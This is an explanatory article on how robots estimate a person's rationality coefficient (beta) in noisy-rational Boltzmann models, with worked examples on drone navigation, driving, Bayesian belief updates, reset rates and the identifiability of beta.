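# Estimating a person's rationality coefficient during interaction: robot motion prediction and simulated driving

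## How robots predict people with a noisy-rational model

A robot that moves among people needs to predict where they will go next. A common way to do this is with the noisy-rational (or Boltzmann) model, which assumes that a person is more likely to choose an action the more she values it. The rationality coefficient, β (beta), sets how strongly her choices depend on those values. Engineers can fix β in advance, but in a line of studies on walking and driving, the robot estimates β from the person's behavior and spreads its prediction over a wider range of actions when she stops behaving as the model describes.

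A small drone might have to cross a room while a person walks to a door. The drone's map shows the door but not the coffee someone has spilled on the floor. The person walks straight ahead for a moment, then swerves around the spill. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case with a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, in a space 3.66 metres square. The planner moved the drone at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person walked at about 1 metre per second. A drone that slow has little chance of dodging at the last moment, so it has to plan around where the person will be. If it predicts that she will walk straight to the door, it will expect her in the wrong place.

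### The formula

The model uses four terms from the theory of sequential decisions. The *state* x is the situation at a given moment, here the person's position on the floor. An *action* u is what she does next, either a step in some direction or no step. A *reward* is a number that scores how well an action serves her aims. For a walker who wants to reach the door by the shortest way, Fisac and colleagues set the reward of a step to minus its length, so each metre subtracts one point. The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(x, u), is the total reward the person can still collect from state x if she takes action u now and does as well as possible afterwards. For the walker, it is minus the sum of the step's length and the distance that then remains to the door.

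The noisy-rational model turns these values into probabilities:

P(u | x) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′))

The sum runs over every action u′ available to the person, so the probabilities add up to one. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference between their Q-values), because the sum cancels. So only differences in value matter, and β sets how strongly they affect the odds. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, regardless of its value. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action, or is split evenly among the best ones if several tie.

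Suppose the person stands three metres from the door and has three actions: a one-metre step toward the door, one to the side, or one straight back. Their Q-values are −3, about −4.16 and −5. The formula then gives:

| β | Toward the door | Sideways | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.05 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 21.6% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 0.0009% | 0.0000002% |

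The rows for 0.05 and 10 use the two fixed values that Fisac and colleagues compared their method against. At 0.05, the forecast is almost a random walk, and at 10, the chance of a sideways step is roughly one in 110,000.

A value of β can be interpreted only if the units of Q are known. If the same distances are measured in centimetres instead of metres, every difference in Q becomes a hundred times larger, so β has to be a hundred times smaller to give the same forecast. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for a robot that moves among several people at once. In its example of a shopper in a grocery store, Q contains squared distances and β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. These values don't mean that the shopper is less rational than a walker with β = 10 in the drone's room.

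### Where the model came from

The formula is much older than its use in robots. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Luce's axiom of choice in mathematical psychology, under which the probability of picking an option equals its desirability divided by the summed desirability of all the options. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, the result is the Luce–Shepard rule, which is the formula above with β equal to 1. The economist Daniel McFadden drew on the same psychology for his multinomial logit models. His own account in Access Magazine starts with a population whose tastes vary, so that the cost and other attributes of each option determine the probability that someone chooses it. The randomness comes from differences in taste and doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

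In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, the cognitive scientists Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) used the formula to model how people infer one another's goals. They proposed that people invert a model of planning to judge which goal would have made the observed path likely. In this account, β governs how often the observed person leaves the rational path "for unexplained reasons".

A separate argument led to the same exponential. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted a probability distribution over driving routes that matched the features of the routes people had taken and assumed nothing else. They used the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one that fits the data, which makes better routes exponentially more likely. They fitted it to GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. Their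 formula has no separate β. Doubling all the reward weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the fitted weights absorb it. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) applied the approach to people on foot, so that a robot could weigh its own travel time against the disturbance it causes them.

The taxi model scores whole routes, whereas the drone's formula scores one step at a time, so they can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Scoring whole routes gives each route a probability of one third, while scoring at each fork gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each. The difference was small in practice. On about 7,400 taxi trips held back for testing, the most likely path under the route-level model overlapped with the driver's real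 path for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step version.

Scoring whole routes has its own problem, which Bobu and colleagues showed in an online study. When offered one good route on the left of an obstacle and an equally short one on the right, 47.5% of participants went left. A second group had the same choice plus two near-copies of the right-hand route. The noisy-rational formula predicts that 23% of this group would go left, because the left route is now one of four, but 41% did. Adjusting β would not have helped much, since routes of equal value get equal probability at every β.

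Researchers still use the formula despite such criticism, partly because it is easy to compute. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) bases a robot helper on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for richer alternatives but also reports two reasonable justifications for the formula. One is the maximum-entropy argument, and the other is a derivation from thermodynamics in which a person has to spend energy to find out which option is best. Neither justification gives a value of β for a person who has not yet been observed.

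### When the person departs from the model

This works as long as the person wants what the reward describes. She is sensibly walking around the spilled coffee, but the drone's reward has no term for a wet floor, so the condition fails. This is called *misspecification*, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters describes her behaviour correctly. Lowering β makes a sideways step more probable, but it also makes a step backwards more probable, and no value of β specifically predicts the path around the spill.

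Baker and colleagues begin with a similar puzzle, in which a woman walking down the street suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be crazy, may have just finished an errand or may have changed her mind. A model that gives her one fixed goal can explain the turn only as erratic behaviour, so β has to account for everything the goal doesn't explain. The researchers compared such a model with the judgements of 16 people who watched animated figures move among obstacles and rated where each was heading. They tried six values of β between 0.25 and 4, and the correlation with the ratings never rose above 0.83. A model in which the figure could switch goals reached 0.98. The experiment measured how onlookers interpret movement rather than how people walk, but in both cases β can indicate that the model is missing something, and adjusting it doesn't add what is missing.

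Habits cause a more persistent form of the same problem. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) considers people whose choices are systematically suboptimal. If someone takes a worse route four days in a row, a noisy-rational model with a fixed reward still confidently predicts the better route on the fifth. The noise is independent across choices, so the model cannot represent a person who reliably picks the second-best option.

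An engineer who fixes β in advance therefore risks either a collision or needless detours. With β at 10, the forecast gives almost no probability to a step off the straight line. The planner of Fisac and colleagues accepts a flight path if its estimated chance of collision is at most 1%, so it treats the floor beside that line as free even while the person is walking onto it. In their simulations of the spill, the drone with this setting came dangerously close to the person. With β at 0.05, the forecast spreads in all directions from wherever the person stands, even if she is heading straight for the door. The drone can then make wide detours around someone entirely predictable.

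A value between the two does not remove the problem, because how well the same person fits the model changes from moment to moment. Some researchers have therefore stopped treating β as a constant. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces it with a function of the state, so that a person can be steady in one situation and erratic in another. *SHARP* (2021), a method for planning around people with a backup safety override, lets β change over time and notes that it is also called "model confidence". Fisac and colleagues prefer that name because they interpret β as a measure of how well the robot's model currently explains the person, regardless of how rational she actually is.

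### Three ways to obtain the coefficient

The simplest way to get a value for β is to assume one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work on learning people's goals often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose a fixed value by rule of thumb. Because β depends on the units of Q, a default of 1 represents different degrees of rationality in different projects.

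Experimenters can estimate β from data by running a *calibration session*. They give a person a task whose reward they have chosen, record what she does, and find the β under which her choices are most probable. Because they know the reward, they can compare each choice with the best one available and count any shortfall as noise. Ghosal and colleagues used such sessions to show that a fitted β lets a machine learn people's goals more accurately than a default does. A session requires the person's time and cooperation, which a stranger crossing the room or the driver in the next lane does not offer. The β fitted on one task also may not suit another, because some tasks are harder to do well than others.

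The remaining way is *online inference*, in which the robot estimates β during the interaction. It keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the quantities it cannot observe, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step the person takes. Fisac and colleagues spread the belief over about ten candidate values of β. Lu and colleagues keep one joint belief over β and the person's destination, starting with every combination equally likely. Online inference can also be used with models other than the noisy-rational one. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a robot that shares control of a machine with a person and updates a distribution over "level-k" models, which differ in how many rounds of reasoning about the other party they assume the person does. The evidence for that method so far comes from simulation.

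Online inference requires nothing extra from the person and can adjust when she changes, but it lacks the known correct reward that makes a calibration session informative. When the walker swerves, the estimate of β falls, much as it would for a careless walker on a dry floor. Both cases may call for the same caution over the drone's next few seconds, but a machine that must estimate how reliably this particular person pursues her goals would have to tell them apart. This leaves open how far inference during the interaction can replace a separate calibration session.

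## Updating the coefficient as the person acts

A robot that infers β online repeats a short calculation each time the person moves. It identifies her action, compares it with what each candidate value of β predicted, and shifts its belief toward the values that predicted it best. Fisac and colleagues described this procedure in 2018, and later systems have mostly kept its core and changed the parts around it.

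### From a movement to a belief

The noisy-rational model assigns probabilities to actions, but sensors measure positions. Fisac and colleagues therefore invert the model of how people move to find the action that would have carried the person from her previous position to her present one. For example, if a walker is ten centimetres further north than she was a tenth of a second ago, she walked north at 1 metre per second. Lu and colleagues point out that this works only for motion models that are *differentially flat*, which here means that the observed states are enough to determine the action. They add that earlier work had relied on this condition without stating it.

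Any error in the measured positions carries over into the recovered action. Fisac and colleagues used infrared cameras that recorded walkers about 235 times a second, and a person walking at 1 metre per second covers only about 4 millimetres between two readings. If the robot compared neighbouring readings, an error of a few millimetres could make a straight step look crooked, and the robot would update the coefficient as if the person had stepped that way.

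The next step is to compute the *likelihood* of the action under each candidate β, which is the probability that the noisy-rational formula gives the action if that β is correct. β can be any number from zero upwards, but a belief over a continuous range would be hard to update in real time, so Fisac and colleagues used ten or so candidates. They spaced them on a logarithmic scale, where each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. This puts more candidates at the low end, where a small change in β alters the forecast most. For example, people with β = 0.1 and β = 1 behave quite differently, while people with β = 10 and β = 11 behave almost identically.

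Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the old belief b to give the new belief b′:

b′(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β̂) b(β̂)

The sum runs over all candidate values β̂. Belief in a candidate rises if the action was more probable under that value than it was on average across the candidates, with the average weighted by the old belief. An action that was improbable under every candidate can therefore still raise the belief in one of them.

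The same update works with predictors that contain no explicit reward. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied it to a neural network that forecasts a driver's steering and acceleration as a bell curve around a most likely value. They divide the curve's variance by β, so a lower β makes the curve wider. This is equivalent to using the noisy-rational formula with a reward that decreases with the squared distance between the driver's action and the predicted one. They keep a belief over only two values of β, a low one and 1, and plan with the belief-weighted average, which can fall anywhere between them. This avoids large jumps in the forecast.

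### A worked example

Suppose a person always has three actions: a step toward her goal with value 0, a step sideways with value −1, and a step away with value −2. The robot considers three values of β and starts with a belief of one third in each. The formula gives these likelihoods:

| β | Toward the goal | Sideways | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
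| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |

She first steps toward the goal. Because the starting beliefs are equal, the robot only has to divide each number in the first column by the column's total, which gives beliefs of about 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. Then she steps sideways. The robot multiplies each of these beliefs by the matching number in the second column and again divides by the total:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | Predicted chance that the next step is toward the goal |
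|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| After a step toward the goal | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| After a sideways step | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.0002 | 0.54 |

The last column averages the three forecasts, weighting each by the belief in it. One sideways step cuts the predicted chance of a step toward the goal from 0.78 to 0.54, so the robot now has to allow for a 0.46 chance that she goes elsewhere.

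Suppose she only stepped around a puddle and now walks straight to her goal. Without any further mechanism, she must take 21 more steps toward it before β = 10 becomes more probable than β = 1. A sideways step is about 5,400 times as probable under β = 1 as under β = 10, but a step toward the goal is only 1.5 times as probable under β = 10 as under β = 1. A high β practically rules out deviations, so a single one is strong evidence against it. Steps toward the goal are common under either value, so each one is only weak evidence for β = 10.

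Quick caution and slow recovery may seem right for a robot near people, but the same arithmetic can also delay caution. Suppose the person's first twenty steps are toward the goal and the next is sideways. The robot's belief in β = 10 is so high by then that it is still 0.39 after the sideways step, and the predicted chance of another step toward the goal is still 0.80. The twenty ordinary steps have made the robot slower to respond to a change in her behaviour, even though they contain no information about whether the floor ahead is wet.

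### Letting old evidence fade

So far the calculation has treated β as a constant that the robot estimates more and more precisely. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as a *hidden state*, which the robot cannot observe directly and which may change over time. Between observations, they add a smoothing step that moves the probabilities of the possible β values slightly closer to equal, so that older observations count for less.

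Nakamura and Bansal write their version of this step as a formula:

belief before the next observation = (1 − ε) × belief after the last one + ε × initial belief

In the formula, ε (epsilon) is the *reset rate*, the probability at each step that the person's β is redrawn from the robot's initial belief. If that belief was uniform, each step mixes in a small, equal share of probability for every candidate value of β.

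In the three-action example, suppose that after every update the robot resets a tenth of its belief, spreading it evenly over the three candidate values of β. The sideways step still cuts the belief in β = 10 to less than 0.0002, but the reset raises it to about 0.03, a third of the tenth. β = 10 then needs 6 steps toward the goal to overtake β = 1, rather than the 21 it needs without the reset. The reset also helps with the delayed response. After twenty steps toward the goal and one sideways, the predicted chance of another step toward the goal is 0.55 with the reset and 0.80 without it.

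The cost shows up when the person is in fact predictable. However long she walks straight to her goal, the robot keeps putting some belief back into the low values of β, so its forecast never becomes as narrow as her behaviour would justify. For the same example, different reset rates give:

| Share of belief reset after each update | Steps toward the goal before β = 10 overtakes β = 1 | Predicted chance of a step toward the goal after a very long run of such steps |
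|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 99.995% |
| 1% | 11 | 99.3% |
| 10% | 6 | 93.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 76.2% |

At a rate of 10%, the robot always assigns a probability of more than 6% to her next step going sideways or away, even if she has never taken such a step. Under the 1% collision limit in Fisac and colleagues' planner, a probability this high can make the robot avoid floor that the person was never going to use. The exact figures depend on the three values of β in the example, but any reset involves the same trade-off between how quickly the robot revises its belief and how confident it can become.

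The effect of a reset rate also depends on how often the robot updates its belief. At 10% per update, the robot assumes a 65% chance that β has been redrawn at least once within ten updates. Those ten updates span one second of walking at ten updates a second, but only about 0.04 seconds at 235 a second, when the robot could hardly accumulate evidence from one stride to the next. Fisac and colleagues describe the smoothing as slow but don't give its rate, so it is hard to judge how much of their robot's behaviour depends on it.

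Lu and colleagues (2026) add a reset that returns the robot's whole belief to uniform when a person leaves one of the known goals in the room, because the evidence about where she was going no longer applies. The belief covers both β and the goal, so the reset also discards whatever the robot had learned about how closely she follows the model. Even if she has walked directly to four shelves in a row, the robot starts the fifth trip with a uniform belief about β.

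If a person has a stable tendency to follow the best path closely or loosely, the filter would measure it best by accumulating evidence for as long as possible, with a reset rate of zero. To detect early that the robot's model has stopped working, the filter needs a higher reset rate so that it discounts old evidence quickly. A single reset rate has to serve both purposes, and the filter's designers have generally set it for early detection.

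### Inferring the goal at the same time

The example assumed that the robot knew the person's goal. Usually the robot has several candidate goals, and a sideways step may be an efficient step toward another of them. In their fullest treatment, Fisac and colleagues propose a joint belief over β and the model's other parameters, θ (theta), which can stand for the goal. The update is the same as before, but the robot now computes a likelihood for every pair of values and divides by the sum over all pairs.

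Adding a goal can reverse the robot's conclusion about β. Suppose the person in the three-action example takes two sideways steps from the start. If the robot knows only the goal ahead, its belief in β = 0.1, which means she chooses almost at random, rises from 0.33 to 0.65, and its belief in β = 10 falls almost to zero. Now add a second goal to the side, for which a sideways step has value 0, a step ahead −1 and a step away −2. If the robot starts with equal belief in all six pairs of goal and β, the same two steps bring its belief in the second goal to 0.90 and its belief in β = 10, which means she almost always chooses the best action for her goal, to 0.57.

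The joint belief also records which β goes with which goal. In this example, β = 10 is credible only if she is heading for the goal to the side. Separate beliefs over β and over goals would also combine β = 10 with the goal ahead, producing a confident forecast in a direction she is not going. Lu and colleagues keep the joint form to avoid assuming that β and the goal are independent. Fisac and colleagues note that θ can be a hidden state too, so the smoothing step can allow for a person who changes her mind about where to go.

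Estimating β and the goal together requires more computation. In one of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used five values of β and 21 goals, or 105 pairs for each person. Each likelihood requires a sum over the model's 96 actions, so one update for one person involves about 10,000 action probabilities. A graphics processor handles this easily. Lu and colleagues store the logarithms of the beliefs because repeated multiplication by small likelihoods can produce numbers too small for a computer to represent. If a belief were rounded to zero, Bayes' rule could never raise it.

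Not every parameter has a short list of candidate values. A walker's speed varies continuously, and so do the weights inside a neural network. For such cases, Fisac and colleagues describe a *"bootstrapped"* version, in which the robot keeps a single running estimate of θ and updates only its belief over β, as if the estimate were exact. Their drone does this with walking speed, for which it uses a running average of recent measurements. (Lu and colleagues use the same word for something else, namely holding the belief fixed while the robot computes a forecast.)

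The bootstrapped version takes little computation, but it leaves the robot's uncertainty about θ out of the belief. An error in the running estimate of θ makes the person's actions look less probable, and since β is the only quantity left to adjust, the robot shifts its belief toward lower values of β. Fisac and colleagues treat a fall in β as a possible sign that θ should be re-estimated, which is useful when re-estimating it constantly would take too much computation.

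*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) uses a different shortcut for a robot that assists a person who is steering it. It doesn't keep a belief over β at all. For each intention that the person might have, it computes the single β that makes her inputs so far most probable. Let D be the extra cost of her path, meaning the cost of what she has done plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cost of the best path from the start. With t steps and k dimensions in each action, the approximation in that work has its maximum at

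β = t k / (2D)

If a person has taken ten steps in two dimensions at an extra cost of 5, the estimate of β is 2. If the extra cost is 20, it is 0.5. Each intention gets its own β, and when all of them are low, none of the known intentions explains the person's inputs well. This estimate doesn't require a list of candidate values. But it averages over the whole path, so it falls only gradually if the person behaves unexpectedly after steering efficiently for a long time. It is also a single number, so it doesn't show how uncertain the robot is after two or three observations.

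### How soon the robot can notice a departure

All these variants need observations before the belief changes, and the person keeps walking in the meantime. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates how long the belief takes to change by treating the learner as a *dynamical system*, a system whose next state follows by a fixed rule from its current state and an input. Engineers have well-developed tools for computing how quickly such a system can reach a given condition. Here the state is the person's position and the robot's current belief, and the input is the person's action. Each action both moves the person and updates the belief through Bayes' rule.

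To find the shortest time in which the robot can become 90% sure that β = 0, the method defines a target set containing every combination of position and belief in which the belief in β = 0 is at least 0.9. It measures how far every other combination is from this set, then works backwards from the end of a fixed time horizon. At each step, for each combination, it considers every action available to the person and keeps the action that brings the system closest to the target. The earliest time at which the system can reach the target is the *time to learn*. One backward computation gives this time for every starting position and initial belief.

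They applied this to a simulated bookstore, where the robot assumes a person wants to reach the door. The person either walks at 0.6 metres per second or stands still, and the robot observes her every 0.4545 seconds. It considers only β = 1 and β = 0, where β = 0 means her steps are purely random. When the robot initially considered both values equally likely, the shortest time to learn that β = 0 ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds over 1,010 starting positions, or two to six observations.

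Where she starts affects how quickly the robot can estimate β, because some places offer more revealing actions than others. In the open area near the door, she can walk directly away from it, which fits poorly with the assumption that she wants to leave. In a corner between shelves, she can only go left or up, and either could begin a route to the door. The three-action example shows the same effect. Suppose β is either 0 or 1 and the robot initially considers both equally likely. If she takes two steps away from the goal, the robot's belief in β = 0 rises to 93%. If a shelf blocks that direction and she can only step sideways or toward the goal, she must take four sideways steps to raise that belief above 90%.

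Detection also takes longer when the robot starts out more confident in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues found this by computing the detection time for eight initial beliefs from 121 positions. In the three-action example with the way back open, a robot that starts with only 10% belief in β = 0 needs four steps away instead of two. If the robot has no reset, a long run of predictable behaviour produces such a belief. The bookstore calculation uses Bayes' rule without a smoothing step, so it doesn't show how much a reset would help.

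These times are a lower bound on the robot's reaction time. They assume that the person chooses the actions that expose the error fastest, and an ordinary shopper has no reason to do that. If she drifts toward a shelf near the route to the door, her steps fit the model almost as well as a direct walk would, and the belief may take far longer to reach 90% or never reach it. The robot also has to compute a new plan and carry it out. Even in the best case, she walks about 0.5 to 1.6 metres before the robot is 90% sure. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot that replans more slowly than the shortest time to learn cannot react in time to behaviour outside its model. They also conclude that robots should be more careful around people in confined places, where their estimates improve slowly.

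The bound applies only to reaching 90% certainty. The forecast begins to widen as soon as the belief shifts, so a robot can give a person more room well before then. The speed of the update also depends on the candidate values. If theceandidates in the three-action example were 0 and 10, a single sideways step would move an even belief to more than 99.9% in β = 0. The robot would then respond at once to a sideways step caused by the puddle, but just as strongly to one caused by a stumble.

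For some plans, the longest time to learn is the more useful number. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an autonomous car turning left across the path of an oncoming driver, who might go straight or turn. The driver's goal was unknown, and β stayed fixed. The car followed a plan that was safe in both cases until a branching time and then committed to one of them, which works only if it knows the driver's goal by then. When the car began with equal belief in both goals and branched after about a third of a second, a time chosen by rule of thumb, the smallest distance between the cars averaged −0.76 metres, meaning that they overlapped. When it waited for the longest time to learn, the average was 0.55 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.77 metres, so waiting did not guarantee a comfortable gap every time. The car that waited also ended up closer to its destination than one that guarded against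 both possibilities throughout, at an average of 3.42 metres away compared with 6.88. Calculating the longest time to learn required assuming that the driver took only actions with a probability of at least 0.27 under her true goal. Without some such limit, she could mislead the car indefinitely.

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) measures both detection time and false alarms, because a detector can easily be fast if false alarms are ignored. Its method builds on CUSUM, an established way to detect that a stream of data has changed. After each prediction, CUSUM computes how many times more probable an error of that size would be if the predictor had stopped working than if it were still working. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero, and raises an alarm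 when the total passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. The floor at zero serves a similar purpose to the reset in the β filter. Without the floor, a long period of good predictions would push the total far below zero, and later failures would take longer to raise an alarm.

Guo and Su also found that no single threshold suits a whole journey. In the driving datasets they examined, prediction errors fell into a low group and a high group even when nothing was wrong. The high group made up 5.9% of the errors for one predictor on highway data and 42.3% for another on city data. Their detector therefore estimates which group the current errors belong to and adjusts its threshold. They report shorter delays and fewer false alarms than with a fixed threshold. A β filter with one reset rate and one list of candidate values probably faces the same difficulty,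 because a filter set to respond promptly on a quiet road may treat ordinary city traffic as a constant departure from the model.

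## Does the coefficient measure the person or the model?

The name "rationality coefficient" suggests that β describes a trait of the person that determines how reliably she picks the option that is best for her. Fisac and colleagues instead interpret it as confidence in the robot's own model. The robot calculates the same number either way, but a trait should stay the same when the person changes rooms or an engineer corrects the robot's map, whereas confidence in the model can change with the room and should rise when the map improves.

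### The case for each reading

Even an observer who knows exactly what a person wants will see that person make mistakes. *Bounded rationality*, a theory from behavioural economics, attributes these mistakes to people's limited ability to work out the best option. The *quantal response function*, one mathematical form of this theory, is the same as the noisy-rational formula. If people differ in how often they make such mistakes, a machine that learns from their choices needs an estimate of how much they differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes β as the precision of a human labeller, someone who judges a machine's outputs to teach it what people want. A precise labeller's answer should change the machine's estimate more than a less precise one's.

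*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) applies the idea to drivers who cut in ahead of another car. Its model scores each cut-in on the gap between the cars, the time to collision and the driver's progress, and gives each score its own rationality parameter. The signs of the three parameters define eight driving styles, one of which is cutting in fast and close with little time to spare. A driver with a negative parameter for the gap may judge gaps badly or may simply not mind a small one. To show that the parameters are traits, researchers would also have to find similar values for the same driver on other roads and other days.

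Fisac and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for reading the coefficient as a measure of the model. Because the model's fit varies between people and situations, they want the robot's caution to vary with it. A robot often can't repair its model on the spot, because it has limited sensors and has seen only a few of the person's movements. If it fitted a richer model to so little data, it could mistake chance movements for a pattern. It can still estimate a single number in real time. The drone's estimate of the walkers' rationality was also lower when a coffee spill lay in their way, and it would be odd to conclude that the spill had made them worse at choosing a route.

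If the robot has the right reward and the right map, the two readings largely agree, because β then mainly measures the person's own noise. A calibration session is meant to meet these conditions, but an ordinary interaction may not.

### Why a value of β means nothing without a fixed reward

The dependence of β on units is one case of a more general ambiguity. Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward by a positive number c. Every action value Q is then also c times as large. If she divides β by c as well, the two changes cancel:

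exp((β/c) × cQ) = exp(βQ)

A walker with β = 2 who loses one point per metre has the same choice probabilities as a walker with β = 1 who loses two points per metre. Nobody could tell by watching a walker whether she chooses more carefully or cares more about distance.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games where an observer knows neither the players' rewards nor their rationality. An observer who assumes the wrong rationality recovers rewards on the wrong scale. Conversely, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) points out that an engineer who assumes a larger reward for reaching a subgoal and leaves β unchanged is modeling the same person as better at choosing.

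Values of β from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies use the same reward on the same scale. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot learns how much a person cares about several features of a task. The paper requires the vector of weights on these features to have length 1, so that β can be compared between one set of weights and another. This convention works only if the features and their units stay the same.

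*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, once β is fixed, a noisy-rational person's complete choice probabilities determine her reward, apart from changes to the reward that leave those probabilities the same. So either β or the scale of the reward has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that β can't be identified without a calibration reward. Fisac and colleagues' drone has no calibration reward, and nothing in the interaction checks whether its assumed penalty of one point per metre is true of the person in the room.

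### Four people with the same low estimate

The three-action example can show how much β leaves out. Each step toward the goal again has value 0, each sideways step −1 and each step away −2. Four people take six steps each:

| Person | Her six steps | What the model would need in order to predict her |
|---|---|---|
| Wanders at random | toward, away, sideways, sideways, away, toward | Nothing would help |
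| Walks efficiently to a goal the robot doesn't know | sideways six times | The missing goal |
| Avoids an obstacle the robot can't see | away twice, sideways twice, toward twice | The obstacle |
| Makes way for the robot, then continues | away three times, toward three times | The effect of the robot on her |

The values of the six steps add up to −6 in every row. In this example, the sum in the noisy-rational formula is the same at every step, so the belief about β depends only on this total and is the same for all four people. If the robot starts with equal belief in 0.1, 1 and 10 and uses no reset, it ends with a belief of 0.86 in 0.1, 0.14 in 1 and almost none in 10. For all four, it forecasts a 41% chance that the next step is toward the goal, 32% sideways and 27% away. A reset would make the order of the steps matter, so someone who finished with several steps toward the goal would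 look more rational, but the robot still couldn't determine why they moved that way.

The forecast suits the random walker reasonably well. But the woman heading for the unknown goal will almost certainly step sideways again, and the robot gives that a probability of only 32%. A random walker takes six sideways steps in a row only once in 729 attempts, so if the robot has a candidate goal to the side, her path so far would make it strongly favour that goal. If it has no such candidate, it can add one where she eventually stops and check whether her earlier steps fit a high β.

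In the hidden obstacle case, the location of the person's swerve is informative. She returns to the direct route once she is past the obstacle, and the next person probably swerves at the same place, which would be a strange coincidence if both were careless. A robot could learn this by mapping where its predictions fail, but a single running estimate of β doesn't record locations.

A person who is making way for the robot is harder to identify, because the robot may have to change its own behaviour to find out. If it stops or moves aside and she immediately walks straight ahead, she had probably been avoiding it. Fisac and colleagues assume that people don't react to the robot. They argue that if people do avoid it, the robot may still benefit, since it was never relying on their cooperation. This is a reasonable argument about collisions, but the estimate of β can still be wrong. A considerate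 person can look erratic, just as cooperative drivers look irrational in simulations when the car's model leaves out interaction.

The robot concludes that a person is walking randomly when the other explanations for their movement have failed. More observations can make this conclusion more likely, but the robot can only rule out explanations it has tested.

### From a low coefficient to caution

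A robot that becomes cautious when β falls relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The person's recent steps have low value under the robot's reward, so its estimate of β is low.
2. A low β means that the model describes her badly at the moment.
3. A model that describes her badly now will also describe her badly over the next few seconds.
4. When the model is unreliable, the robot should plan for a wider range of movements.

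The step from low value to low β is just Bayes' rule. A low β usually does mean that the model describes the person poorly, but the random walker is an exception. For her, β = 0 is the correct model, and the forecast is wide because she really is unpredictable. The robot should still be cautious around her. Planning for a wider range of movements is sensible if that range includes what she does and the extra caution isn't itself dangerous, as an unexpected stop in traffic can be.

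The weakest premise is that poor fit now predicts poor fit over the next few seconds. This holds for the woman walking to an unknown goal, at least until she arrives. But once the woman avoiding an obstacle is past it, the robot gives extra room to someone who has become predictable again. If the robot backs off from the person making way for it, she has no more reason to deviate, so the poor fit may disappear because the robot reacted to it.

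Fisac and colleagues estimate β online because the model's fit varies over time, and that variation makes this premise harder to defend. The faster the fit varies, the less the fit over the last few steps predicts the fit over the next few. The right reset rate depends on how long spells of poor fit last, which researchers could measure by recording how often one badly predicted movement is followed by another two or three seconds later. In their comparison, Fisac and colleagues measured the drone's distance from the person and its travel time, which test the whole system rather than this premise.

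The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the person is heading for a coffee machine just to the side of the door, and the robot's model includes only the door as a goal. From across the room, the two routes are almost the same, so every step fits the model, β rises and the forecast narrows. Then she turns toward the machine, just when the forecast gives that turn the lowest probability. Her earlier steps could not have revealed the error, because they were equally good steps toward either place.

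### Using β to detect a missing reward

Bobu and colleagues study this problem for a robot arm that learns household tasks from people. Here the robot estimates the reward it should follow itself, but the calculation is similar. The robot considers three features: how efficiently it moves, how close it keeps a cup to the table and how close the cup comes to a laptop. It keeps a joint belief over 19 ways of weighting these features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Some weighting should explain the person's behaviour with a high β if she cares about one of the features, whereas every weighting should require a low β if she cares about something else. Bobu and colleagues call this use of β *situational confidence*.

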